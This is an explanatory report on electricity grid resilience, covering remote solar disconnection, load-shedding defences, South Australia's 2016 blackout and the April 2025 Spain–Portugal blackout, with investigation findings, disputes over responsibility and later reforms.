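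In August 2025 SA Power Networks tested remote disconnection on 65,000 sites. According to its bulletin, only 0.6% of the sites that disconnected failed to reconnect, which is reassuring for customers. The bulletin does not give the share of sites that disconnected on command, which matters more for the grid, but it puts overall compliance with installation rules at 94%.

### When many devices follow the same rule

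When many devices share the same settings, they can all disconnect at once and turn a small disturbance into a large one. AEMO estimates that 13% of South Australia's rooftop solar disconnected when the state separated from the rest of the national grid. One manufacturer's protection setting also disconnected about 42% of its home batteries in the state for 75 seconds. A week later, while the state was still separated, the same setting disconnected about 70% of them, although voltage and frequency were within normal limits. The manufacturer has since disabled the setting on batteries registered to provide frequency services. By contrast, Tesla's virtual power plant delivered the full 20 MW it had contracted to supply on the day of the separation. Rooftop solar also disconnected during the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

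A shared price signal can make demand jump even when no equipment has failed. If all 60,000 of South Australia's home batteries began charging at 5 kW when the price fell below the same level, demand would rise by 300 MW within seconds. When the state was running as an island in 2022, that would have upset the balance more than the 190 MW loss AEMO was prepared to risk. If each battery waited a random time of up to ten minutes, demand would rise by about 30 MW a minute, which power plants could follow much more easily. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical smart-grid scenario in which AI trading agents herd in a similar way.

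Controllers can also hunt, meaning they keep reversing each other's corrections. When SA Power Networks raised the voltage in 2022, some inverters disconnected. This lowered the voltage at the house enough for them to reconnect, which raised it again. An estimated 10–15% of systems cycled this way, some every 10 to 20 minutes for hours. Total output still fell as intended because the cycles were spread out across the network. Larger plants can oscillate too, and National Grid's *Field performance assessment of advanced grid support functions implemented via plant controllers* includes oscillations induced by reactive power among its test results. Engineers reduce hunting by making some controllers slower than others and by setting a range in which controllers do not act, such as the flat part of the voltage curve between 220 and 240 V.

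### Who has authority over a customer's device

A customer's right to refuse depends on the kind of control. Customers must accept the voltage curve to connect to the network, and usually only an accredited person, such as a solar installer, can change the settings. Customers normally join a virtual power plant by contract.

Some export limits are adjusted remotely, but only if the customer agrees. SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports offered to all customers in South Australia* describes the choice most customers have between a fixed limit of 1.5 kW per phase and a flexible limit of up to 10 kW. Customers who refuse remote adjustment give up most of their possible exports. More than 88% of eligible customers have chosen the flexible limit since the wider roll-out began in 2023.

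During the trial, only 36% of applications were for the flexible limit, partly because some customers lacked compatible equipment and partly because some did not know they had a choice. When SA Power Networks surveyed ten people on the fixed limit, eight had never heard of the flexible one, and six then switched. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the installer often makes the decision. Endeavour Energy, another Australian network company, is making the flexible limit the default for eligible new and upgraded systems from November 2026 (*Flexible exports*).

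Customers have much less freedom to refuse emergency disconnection. Anyone who has installed or upgraded solar in South Australia since 28 September 2020 has had to appoint a "relevant agent" who can disconnect the system remotely. Owners of older systems have no such duty, but raising the grid voltage can switch off their panels too. Western Australia lets customers opt out of its scheme if they accept a permanent export limit and give up all payment for exports.

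AEMO treats emergency disconnection as a last resort, but has recommended that all new solar in every region be capable of it, with protection against attackers taking over the remote controls. Customers have had few ways to check how network companies use their everyday powers. In late 2025 SA Power Networks was still building a display to show households the export limits it sends to their inverters.

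## Automatic defences against cascading blackouts

The loss of one line or power plant becomes a regional blackout when it makes other equipment disconnect in turn. The N-1 rule guards against single failures, but a storm can break several lines at once. Grid operators therefore also have automatic defences, most of which deliberately disconnect parts of the grid, such as customers, power plants or a link to a neighbouring region, to save the rest. These defences usually act within seconds, so people have to control them beforehand, by choosing their settings and limiting how heavily the grid is loaded.

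### How a cascade spreads

A cascade of overloads, in which each line that trips pushes its power onto others, usually takes minutes. A broken wire started such a cascade in July 2025, according to the expert panel's findings in ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). The grid survived the loss of the first line, but a couple of minutes later generation in one area fell unexpectedly, which overloaded the lines around it. One of those lines disconnected, and then the area's last two connections tripped. With far more demand than generation, the area collapsed at once, even though automatic load shedding operated.

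Voltage collapse starts with a shortage of reactive power. As voltage falls, capacitors supply less reactive power, while lines consume more because they carry more current. Some transformers automatically raise the voltage for customers, which restores demand and worsens the shortage. The collapse usually develops over several seconds or longer.

Two regions can also fall out of step, which engineers call loss of synchronism. Power flows along a line between them because the voltage cycle at one end runs slightly ahead of the cycle at the other, by an angle δ:

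power = (*V*₁ × *V*₂ / *X*) × sin δ

*V*₁ and *V*₂ are the voltages at the two ends, and *X* is the line's opposition to alternating current. The flow is greatest when the phase angle between the two voltages is 90°. If a region needs more power than that, the angle keeps growing and the line delivers less. Low voltage reduces the maximum, so if both ends fall to 90% of normal, the line can carry only 81% as much.

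Relays can spread any of these failures by disconnecting healthy equipment. Many lines have a distance relay, which divides voltage by current and treats a low result as a short circuit. If voltage falls to 70% of normal while current doubles, the result falls to 35% of normal, and the relay may disconnect a healthy line when the grid needs it.

### Load shedding when frequency falls

Relays in substations measure frequency and disconnect groups of customers at successively lower thresholds. In South Australia, they disconnect the first group when frequency falls below 49 Hz and the last by 47.5 Hz, according to AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017). Each relay and its circuit breaker take 150 to 250 milliseconds to act. Power plants no longer have to stay connected below 47 Hz.

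People set all these numbers beforehand. The Reliability Panel sets Australia's frequency limits, and national rules required large customers and network connections to make at least 60% of their demand available for shedding. Network companies do most of the design and monitoring, under rules made by the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC). Control room operators can see the shedding happen but have no time to approve or stop it.

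Whether the stages work depends on how fast frequency falls. Suppose an isolated grid loses 900 MW of supply and has five stages, with thresholds at 49.0, 48.6, 48.2, 47.8 and 47.5 Hz. Each stage disconnects 200 MW of demand 0.25 seconds after frequency reaches its threshold. By the formula for the initial fall, frequency drops at 0.25 Hz per second if spinning machines store 90,000 MW-seconds of kinetic energy, at 3 Hz per second if they store 7,500, and at 6 Hz per second if they store 3,750. The calculation leaves out governors.

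| Initial fall | Time to reach 49 Hz | Frequency when the first customers lose power | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 Hz per second | 4 seconds | 48.94 Hz | Four stages disconnect within 14 seconds, and governors have time to cover the remaining 100 MW |
| 3 Hz per second | 0.33 seconds | 48.25 Hz | All five stages disconnect, and the fall stops at about 47.4 Hz |
| 6 Hz per second | 0.17 seconds | 47.5 Hz | Frequency passes 47 Hz after 0.54 seconds, with only two stages disconnected |

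In the fastest case, frequency reaches the last load-shedding threshold just as the first breakers open. AEMO found a similar limit when it simulated South Australia's grid. It had high confidence that load shedding could stop a fall of up to 3 Hz per second, but found it very unlikely to stop a fall faster than 4 Hz per second.

Shortening the delay would help, but a relay needs time to measure frequency accurately. A sudden jump in the voltage cycle can produce a false reading, and a relay that acted on it would cut off customers unnecessarily.

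### Other automatic defences

**Low-voltage load shedding** protects an area that is short of reactive power. Relays measure the local voltage and disconnect nearby customers if it stays too low for a set time, typically several seconds. Engineers choose the threshold and delay from studies of each area, and the delay must be longer than the brief voltage dip that every short circuit causes. The method therefore suits slow voltage collapses. It would not have prevented the 2016 South Australian blackout, in which voltages collapsed within a few hundred milliseconds and then rose too high once the state's grid separated from its neighbour's.

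**Remedial action schemes** take a preset action when a particular line or plant fails or becomes overloaded. One in South Australia reduces the output of the Waterloo wind farm if a nearby line carries too much power. Engineers use simulations to find dangerous conditions and program the response, so the scheme does not have to diagnose the problem when it happens.

After South Australia's 2016 blackout, AEMO simulated a scheme for the state's main link to Victoria. When the voltage phase angle between the link's two ends exceeded 60°, the scheme disconnected up to 600 MW of customer load in three blocks, the first within 100 milliseconds. This kept the state connected in the simulations. Disconnecting customers quickly after the link had opened failed at low and medium demand, largely because the resulting high voltage tripped power plants.

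Such schemes also add risks. AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) recommends them where a danger is present for much of the year and the scheme can be simple. For dangers that arise only in unusual conditions, it favours reducing flows on vulnerable links beforehand. This makes power more expensive for a few hours but gives people time to make the decision.

**Controlled islanding** splits the grid along boundaries chosen in advance. The simplest version uses a relay on a link between two regions. The relay tracks how quickly the ratio of voltage to current changes, which distinguishes a gradual slide out of step from the sudden jump of a short circuit, and opens the link before equipment is damaged. Each side then needs roughly as much generation as demand, or enough load shedding to make up the difference. A fixed relay can only split the grid where it is installed,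 which may not be the best place. In 2016 South Australia's grid was separating at a point inside the state, but the relay was on the link to Victoria.

**Fast battery response** adds power instead of disconnecting customers. A battery's controls measure frequency and can raise output within a fraction of a second, using settings the owner and grid operator agree on beforehand. In the 6 Hz per second example, a 300 MW battery that reached full output after 0.2 seconds would stop the frequency from falling below about 47.6 Hz. However, the fourth stage's timer would already be running, and that stage would cut off 200 MW more than necessary.

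In 2017 AEMO judged that a response taking a full second would probably come too late after a separation like the one in 2016, and that batteries would have to work alongside load shedding. However, batteries supply real power without the jump in voltage that disconnecting customers causes.

### South Australia's blackout of 28 September 2016

AEMO was operating South Australia's grid on the day of the blackout, so its report partly describes its own decisions. The report's sequence of events is based on high-speed recordings from power plants and substations, which makes that part more reliable than a reconstruction from memory.

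Just before the collapse, wind farms supplied 883 MW of the state's 1,826 MW of demand, gas plants 330 MW, and two links to Victoria 613 MW. The Heywood link carried most of the imports. Because few gas units were running, spinning machines stored only about 3,000 MW-seconds. The events below are in eastern standard time:

1. **4:16:46 to 4:18:14 pm.** Five short circuits caused six voltage dips. The first was on a local line in Adelaide. Tornadoes with winds of 190–260 km/h caused the rest by damaging three high-voltage lines at places some 170 km apart. Relays cleared every fault on time.
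2. **4:18:08 to 4:18:15 pm.** Wind turbines stayed connected through the early dips, but eight wind farms had a setting that limited how many they would ride through in two minutes. Five farms had a limit of two dips and three had a limit of five. As they passed their limits, their turbines stopped or disconnected. A ninth farm dropped to zero during each dip and recovered slowly. Together the nine lost 456 MW in less than seven seconds.
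3. **4:18:15 pm.** The Heywood link made up the difference, and its flow rose to about 890 MW. Its wires could carry that much, but voltages in South Australia were collapsing and the state was falling out of step with Victoria.
4. **4:18:15.8 pm.** A relay detected the loss of synchronism and opened both circuits of the link, as designed. The state lost about half its supply.
5. **4:18:16 pm.** Frequency fell at about 6 Hz per second. Within roughly half a second it was below 47 Hz, the remaining power plants disconnected, and 850,000 customers had no power.

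The local network had about 1,150 MW of demand available for load shedding. Relays covering about 932 MW appear to have started operating, but for most of them the grid lost power before the relay finished timing or the breaker opened.

Load shedding had worked in three similar separations, all of which began with the loss of generation in the state. The fourth column below applies the standard formula to AEMO's figures for stored energy and peak flow on the link.

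| Separation | Stored energy (MW-seconds) | Peak flow on the link | Estimated initial fall | Did load shedding work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | 10,693 | 950 MW | 2.2 Hz per second | Yes |
| March 2004 | 7,617 | 825 MW | 2.7 Hz per second | Yes |
| March 2005 | 11,127 | 900 MW | 2.0 Hz per second | Yes |
| September 2016 | 3,000 | 890 MW | 7.4 Hz per second | No |

The estimates are rough, and the 2016 estimate is higher than the 6 Hz per second AEMO measured. But the flows were similar in all four cases, while the stored energy in 2016 was less than half that in any earlier case.

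Wind power therefore contributed to the blackout through the turbine settings and by displacing spinning machines. Changes in wind strength were not a material cause. When AEMO simulated the storm without the losses caused by the settings, South Australia stayed connected to Victoria, even with a fourth line down and another 200 MW of wind power lost to high winds. Even if more spinning machines had slowed the fall in frequency after separation, the state might still have blacked out, because the roughly 800 MW of demand left after full load shedding might have exceeded the remaining generation.

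Manufacturers had limited how many voltage dips their turbines would ride through, to protect them from mechanical stress and overheating. AEMO did not know about the limits because they were missing from the computer models that wind farm owners had submitted. The performance standards did not specify how many dips in a row a plant must withstand. The wind farm owner AGL responded that its turbines had performed as designed and complied with their licences and those standards.

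Based on forecasts of gusts up to 120 km/h, AEMO had also decided that morning that no extra precautions were needed. It did not review the decision when the forecast rose to 140 km/h. The forecasts did not include tornadoes, and AEMO concluded that a review would have changed nothing. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Black System Event Compliance Report* found that AEMO had failed to take all reasonable steps to keep itself informed of abnormal conditions, but had not breached its core duties on system security.

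The first customers had power again by 7 pm, and 80–90% of the demand that could be restored was back by midnight, but the last customers waited until 11 October. One of the two power plants under contract to restart the grid failed because of the switching sequence used, and the other's emergency generator tripped soon after starting.

### What changed after the blackout

Wind farm owners raised the limits of two dips to between 6 and 19, and the limits of five dips to 20. The lowest new limit, six, equals the number of dips on the day of the blackout, so a worse storm could still reach it. On 3 March 2017, three severe faults hit the grid within two seconds and several gas units disconnected. The wind farms with the lowest original limits stayed connected. AEMO thought some or all of those turbines would probably have disconnected under the old settings. Flow on the Heywood link reached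 960 MW, more than in 2016, but voltage recovered quickly and the link stayed connected.

In October 2016 a state minister ordered that flows on the link be kept low enough that frequency would fall by no more than 3 Hz per second if both its circuits failed. With 3,000 MW-seconds of stored energy, the formula gives a maximum flow of about 360 MW. The rule restricted imports about 15% of the time over the next five months. But it covers only a failure of the link itself. If the state had been importing 360 MW and then lost 456 MW of wind power, the link would have carried 816 MW, and losing it then would have made frequency fall by nearly 7 Hz per second.

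The day before the minister's order, AEMO began requiring at least three large conventional units to stay online because it suspected that low inertia had contributed to the collapse. It also sent severe weather warnings directly to its control rooms and trained staff to interpret them. AEMC's *SA black system review final report* proposed letting AEMO limit flows and direct generators in abnormal conditions, even when no one could predict which equipment would fail.

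A special arrangement used to let AEMO limit flows on the link when it expected destructive winds. The AEMC Reliability Panel ended the arrangement in *Revoking the SA protected event* (2023) because AEMO could manage the risk under its revised general procedure for unusual conditions.

A new line to New South Wales makes South Australia less likely to be cut off from the rest of the grid when one link is lost. AEMO's *System security and reliability in relation to Project EnergyConnect* (2026) describes this as a key benefit. The separation of November 2022 did not test the state's defence against a sudden shortage, because the state was exporting power at the time.

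### How the defences themselves fail

Automatic defences sometimes operate when they should not. In the last moments of the 2016 blackout, distance relays tripped several lines that had no short circuit. AEMO attributed this partly to relays that lacked a function to block them during power swings between regions, and partly to the extremely low frequency and voltage. The grid was already collapsing, so these trips did not cause the blackout, but in a milder disturbance they could have turned a recoverable problem into a cascade. A faulty remedial action scheme could disconnect hundreds of megawatts of customer load even on a healthy grid.

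One defence can also undermine another. Disconnecting customers, known as load shedding, removes equipment that consumes reactive power and leaves lines lightly loaded, so voltage rises. High voltage can then trip power plants, which lowers frequency and triggers more load shedding. Voltages rose by up to 20% in past events when South Australia separated from the rest of the grid, and two gas units tripped on high voltage in 2016. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, load shedding delayed the collapse but pushed voltage higher, according to AEMO's 2026 review. Switching on equipment that absorbs reactive power could offset the rise, but in South Australia this took 5–10 seconds, far longer than load shedding.

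Settings and records can also become outdated without anyone noticing until an emergency. In 2026 AEMO was still checking whether Australia's load-shedding schemes were adequate, and had already found customers who should have been included but were not. Network companies also reported that some available protection schemes had not been enabled during bushfires. AEMO notes that once a plant is fully operating, its owner has little incentive to correct a known fault unless it restricts the plant's output.

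### Adapting load shedding to rooftop solar

Rooftop solar has made the original load-shedding settings less reliable. Suppose one stage covers four circuits. Two consume 30 MW each, one consumes 10 MW, and one exports 20 MW of solar power. Disconnecting all four reduces net demand on the grid by only 50 MW. Disconnecting only the three that consume power would reduce it by 70 MW.

With a method called dynamic arming, relays also measure the direction of the flow. Each relay automatically blocks its own load-shedding function while its circuit is exporting power and restores it when the circuit consumes power again. The method was introduced in South Australia in May 2021, according to AEMO's *Adapting and managing Under Frequency Load Shedding at times of low demand*. That December the state made it a legal requirement through the Office of the Technical Regulator's *Technical Regulator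 Emergency Standards* (2021), which required the network company to change or install relays. Nobody has to approve each change, and it would be impractical to do so when passing clouds alter the flow on hundreds of circuits.

Dynamic arming prevents load shedding from making a shortage worse, but it does not increase the demand available to shed. Energy-Storage.news' *Grid security trumps battery storage economics as AEMO directs Torrens Island operations* reported that South Australia had had 112 hours of negative demand on the main grid since the start of 2025, meaning that local generation exceeded the state's entire consumption. *Distributed PV Integration*, from ESIG, an international group of grid engineers, describes two further remedies: adding more customers to the scheme and limiting imports when too little demand is available to shed. South Australia has limited imports this way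 since 2020.

Dividing the network more finely would leave more demand available to disconnect, because some customers on a circuit that exports 20 MW overall are still consuming power. In 2023 AEMO studied dynamic arming in Victoria at three levels: high-voltage local lines, the smaller lines they feed, and individual homes through smart meters. Control at the level of homes could single out those drawing power, but it would depend on many more devices working within a fraction of a second. By July 2026 dynamic arming was under way in South Australia, and other states were still considering it.

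Switching off solar beforehand also increases the demand that load shedding can remove. Recent trials of this have gone better than South Australia's attempt in 2022, when 25–42% of smaller systems responded to remote commands. In December 2025 three Victorian network companies sent an hour-long command to all their remotely controllable solar systems at once, and reported that more than 90% of sites responded, reducing output by 54 MW. Another company, Jemena, ran four 15-minute tests in March 2026, and 88% of the sites it had successfully set up responded. Some manufacturers' equipment was timing out, and Jemena worked with them to fix it. These were planned tests, whereas in 2022 storms had disrupted the phone and internet connections that carry the commands.

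Grid operators cannot test load shedding on a live grid without blacking out customers, so they rely on simulation. For its 2026 review, AEMO modelled progressively larger losses of generation in each region until the simulated grid failed. It found that batteries and new lines would make the grid more resilient, but that a large loss could still destabilise the link between Queensland and New South Wales when the link was running close to its southward limit. Such models are useful only if they include the settings of the real equipment, and AEMO's models in 2016 lacked the most important one.

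## The blackout in Spain and Portugal of April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. The weather was mild and sunny, so the blackout offers little evidence about resilience to storms, but it shows how fast a modern grid can fail. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The failure spread through high voltage rather than overloaded lines. Power plants disconnected to protect their equipment, and each disconnection raised the voltage at the plants that remained.

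A panel of 49 experts published its final report on the blackout in March 2026. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a page from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, lists the members. They came from grid operators and regulators across Europe, including Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and its regulator, the CNMC. Experts from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect, led the work. The panel looked for technical causes and left liability to the national authorities.

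### Little margin against high voltage

At midday, wind and solar plants produced about 70% of Spain's electricity, much of it in the south-west. In the lecture *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026), a power systems researcher at Imperial College London, says that only ten conventional plants were automatically adjusting their reactive power to control voltage, and that few of them were in the south. Plants in the north were too far away to have much effect on voltage in the south.

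Spanish rules required most renewable plants to run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 MVAr (the unit of reactive power) for every megawatt it produces. If its output falls by 500 MW, it absorbs about 100 MVAr less, and the voltage rises. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that almost all other grids with a large share of renewables gave up this practice ten to twenty years ago.

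Spain also relied on shunt reactors, coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Control room operators switched most of them on and off by hand.

In *The Iberian Blackout*, Alalem Albustami and Taha (2025) cite the panel's figures for southern Spain just before the final voltage rise. Plants operating at a fixed power factor were absorbing 2,300 MVAr, connected reactors 1,300 MVAr and conventional units only 74 MVAr. Almost two-thirds of the absorption came from plants that could not respond to voltage, and that share would be lost if they disconnected.

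Spain's legal voltage limits left almost no safety margin. Spain allowed its 400 kV lines to reach 435 kV, while the usual European limit is 420 kV. Power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so some could legally disconnect at the top of the permitted range.

### Two oscillations and their side effect

Between 12:03 and 12:08, power and voltage on the Iberian grid oscillated about 0.63 times a second. The panel traced this oscillation to power electronics in southern Spain, and Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at a solar plant that the investigators have not named. From 12:19 to 12:22, the whole Iberian grid oscillated against the eastern end of the European grid about once every five seconds, a pattern engineers already knew well.

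Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure for damping oscillations. Their actions had side effects on voltage:

- **They reconnected ten 400 kV lines.** This tied the grid together more tightly, but it also spread the same power over more lines, and lightly loaded lines produce reactive power.
- **They cut exports to France by reducing solar output in the south.** This lightened the lines further, and the solar plants absorbed less reactive power as their output fell.
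- **They switched off some shunt reactors.** Voltage had dipped during the oscillations, and removing reactors raised it again.

The oscillations died down, and by 12:32 voltages had settled below 420 kV, within even the stricter European limit. The panel judged the damping successful, but the actions had also made a different kind of failure more likely.

EPRI is more critical, arguing that the operators treated the symptoms, since oscillations kept returning that morning. It also asks why nobody started hydropower plants, which many grids use for damping. Iberdrola and Endesa, two utilities in dispute with Red Eléctrica over the blackout, paid for the review, which EPRI wrote before the panel's final report. Its criticism is still compatible with the panel's finding, because operators can stop an oscillation without removing its cause, and a procedure for natural swings between regions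 may not suit an oscillation driven by a faulty controller.

### The last 90 seconds

Power Magazine gives the sequence from the panel's report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar plants lose another 208 MW, and net demand on distribution networks rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
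| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects |

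The three disconnections between 12:32:57 and 12:33:18 totaled 2,010 MW. With the earlier 500 MW reduction, Spain had lost over 2.5 GW in 78 seconds.

The Granada plants were absorbing 165 MVAr when their transformer tripped, more than twice as much as all the conventional units in the south. Losing them raised the voltage because their absorption stopped and because the lines that had carried their power became more lightly loaded and so consumed less reactive power. In the overvoltage cascade that followed, voltage rose at other plants until their relays tripped too, which removed more absorption.

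Rooftop solar added to the voltage rise. Many small systems disconnected as the voltage rose, according to data from two inverter manufacturers. The homes then drew their power from the grid, and some appliances used more power because of the high voltage. This changed the power flows and reduced the load on parts of the transmission network, which raised the voltage further.

An operator watching the transmission voltage would have had little warning of the first trip. The 400 kV side of the transformer at Granada was at 417.9 kV, still within limits. But the relay measured the 220 kV side, where a fixed setting made the voltage higher relative to normal. The relay was set to trip without delay at 10% above normal. Alalem Albustami and Taha point out that standard contingency analysis does not account for such relays, so it can show a grid as secure when the next small change would start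 a cascade.

Portugal is a useful comparison because it requires renewable plants to help control voltage. No Portuguese generation had disconnected by 12:33:18, and Bialek concludes that the collapse of Spain's grid brought down Portugal's. The countries also had different voltage limits, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that requirement.

### What a simulated cascade depends on

Alalem Albustami and Taha reproduced the mechanism on a model grid with 2,000 nodes and 26 renewable plants in the affected area. They reduced renewable output by 708 MW over 48 seconds, as happened in Spain, and then changed one condition at a time.

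| Change to the model | Plants that disconnected before separation | Separation from the main grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 seconds after the first trip |
| Renewable plants respond to voltage | 0 | None |
| Plants go on absorbing reactive power after they trip | 6 | 40 seconds after the first trip |
| Plants start a little further below their trip settings (3% instead of 1%) | 4 | 17 seconds after the first trip |
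| Relays wait 0.05 seconds instead of 1 second | 26 | 2 seconds after the first trip |

These results support the panel's explanation, particularly the importance of letting renewable plants respond to voltage, but they do not measure what would have happened in Spain. In the model, voltage rises more slowly than it did in Spain, and the plants then disconnect faster. The panel's static models also underestimated the voltage rise, reproducing only 3–4 kV of the 16–17 kV increase at Granada, which took about a minute.

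Missing records prevented the panel from establishing why some plants disconnected. Some plant owners told the panel they had no fault records, and distribution companies had no actual output data for generators below 1 MW, according to pv magazine.

### Manual control was too slow

At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Connecting reactors had helped to steady the voltage until then. The remaining 42% could have absorbed more reactive power, but the operators did not have enough time to decide on the switching and carry it out. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, and that only equipment that adjusts its reactive power automatically could have limited the voltage.

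Operators were already busy that morning. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage, mostly on reactors and lines. Control room software that tests the grid's security typically runs every five or ten minutes, so an operator working quickly can make another change before the software has checked the last one. EPRI could not establish which tools Red Eléctrica's operators had or how well these worked.

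The operators also could not see in real time how far the reactive power that generators absorbed differed from what they were supposed to absorb. Red Eléctrica checked this afterwards, using samples taken every five minutes, and the final voltage rise and collapse took less time than that. A conventional plant complied if it met its target in 75% of each hour's samples. The panel found that several large plants failed to do so, and the rules set no financial penalty for this.

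Planners had hours before the blackout to decide whether to schedule another plant in the south. A conventional plant was reported unavailable on the evening of 27 April, and nobody replaced it. The schedule for 28 April had the fewest voltage-controlling units of any day in 2025 recorded by the time EPRI wrote.

### Automatic control failed too

Faster automation alone would not have been enough, because much of the equipment that failed was already automatic. Some relays were set to trip below the required voltage, and others tripped immediately, with no delay to let a brief voltage rise pass. Renewable plants held a fixed power factor, as their owners had configured them to, which made the voltage swings larger.

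Load shedding also worked as designed, but it was not designed to deal with high voltage. Cutting off customers raised the voltage further, and more plants tripped. In the simulation by Alalem Albustami and Taha, load shedding disconnected 6.6 GW of demand in half a second. Voltage at the remaining plants rose to 31% above normal, and nearly all of them disconnected.

In *The Race between Protection and Control*, Alalem Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026) compare how fast relays and voltage controls act. They assume that a manually switched reactor takes effect after 30 seconds and an electronically controlled one after 0.15 seconds. A renewable plant can change its reactive power in about 0.1 seconds, and the fastest dedicated devices respond in 0.02 seconds. The relays in their tests had delays of between zero and one second.

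In four model grids, automatic controls could protect every plant when relays waited at least 0.16 seconds before tripping. With a delay of 0.02 seconds or less, no control could protect some of the plants after certain faults, however much reactive power was available. An instantaneous relay like the one at Granada therefore limits what automatic reactors can do after a sudden jump in voltage. Automatic reactors could still have helped in Spain, because the voltage there climbed for almost a minute before the first large trip.

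### Why more inertia would not have helped

The panel found in simulations that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with Europe even with much higher inertia, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) by UKERC, a British energy research centre. Early commentary had often blamed a lack of inertia, but the plants were disconnecting because of voltage, not frequency, and their loss quickly weakened the forces that keep generators in step.

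In South Australia's 2016 blackout, unlike this one, low inertia left load shedding almost no time to work. More conventional plants might still have helped in Spain by controlling voltage. The panel's simulations show that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and properly configured solar and wind plants can supply that reserve too.

UKERC and the energy think tank Ember say renewables did not cause the blackout. Bialek puts more weight on Spain's rapid growth in renewables, but he faults the country for not adapting its controls to them. The evidence fits Bialek's view best. The way Spain connected and regulated its renewable plants was a major cause, but solar power does not make such a collapse unavoidable.

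### Restarting the grid

Most power plants need outside electricity to start, so engineers restored the Spanish grid using hydropower plants that can start without it and power from France and Morocco. Several attempts to restart areas independently failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and those areas had to wait for power from neighbouring ones. Voice communications also failed at distribution companies and power plants, though the transmission operators' own systems kept working. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 am and Spain's transmission network at about 4 am.

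The CNMC, Spain's competition regulator, called the recovery "swift and effective" in a report of 30 September 2026, but found that nobody had tested the whole process beforehand. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports that some power stations in the restart plans were unavailable when operators needed them. The panel wants realistic restart tests at least every three years and communication systems that can work for 24 hours without public networks.

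### Who was responsible

Red Eléctrica said in response to the final report that it "did not fail". The company said the panel had found no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). It can also point to the conventional plants that absorbed less reactive power than they should have. UKERC adds that the operator had already identified the problem with renewable plants and was waiting for approval to change the rules.

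The generating companies blame the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. In June 2026 the president of their association, Aelec, said that the operator had run the grid on the day of the blackout with the year's lowest level of conventional generation and accused it of ignoring repeated warnings about voltage, as Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports.

These accounts contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Red Eléctrica may have scheduled too few plants to control voltage, and some of those plants may also have performed badly. The panel found no single cause and also criticised the rules. The CNMC is not impartial about those rules, since it had confirmed that Spanish voltages could reach 435 kV.

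The CNMC nevertheless has to decide on penalties. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that only three cases, those against Red Eléctrica's parent company Redeia, Iberdrola and ANAT, concern "very serious" infringements. By 3 December 2026 the regulator had calculated its first proposed fines. These are for minor infringements, with a maximum of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

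### What has changed since

The panel recommends that grid operators automate shunt reactors, monitor their reactive power reserves in real time, and check every plant's relay thresholds and delays, including those on transformers that several plants share. It also says that Spain should keep its 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV, and that renewable plants should respond to voltage wherever possible. Emergency plans should cover fast voltage rises as well as falling frequency. These recommendations are not binding, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

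As an immediate precaution, Red Eléctrica ran more gas plants, which can control voltage. This cost wind and solar producers €120 million, according to Economía Digital's *El mecanismo antiapagón de Red Eléctrica le cuesta 120 millones* (2026). The CNMC later cut the company's incentive payment for operating the grid in 2025 by 84%, partly because it used so much gas, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). Such a payment scheme can discourage caution, because the operator loses money when it keeps extra plants running.

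A lasting remedy is to have renewable plants control voltage, and this is well under way. Red Eléctrica had authorised 15 GW of renewable capacity to do so by the end of October 2026, about 46% of the 32.5 GW that could, according to *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026). The total had risen by 5 GW in three months, and the use of gas plants to support the grid had fallen. The government has also approved a decree with new technical requirements for connecting to the grid, according to *El Gobierno actualiza los requisitos técnicos de conexión* (Ingenieros.es).

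Better records may help with the next investigation. Endesa has installed sensors that record the state of the grid every 20 milliseconds, or once per cycle at 50 Hz, according to El Periódico de la Energía's *Endesa incorpora una nueva generación de sensores para monitorizar la red eléctrica* (2026).

Progress on the reactors is less clear. In March 2026 Red Eléctrica said many of the panel's recommendations were already in place or on the way, but did not say whether the reactors now switch automatically.

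## Machine learning and AI agents in grid control

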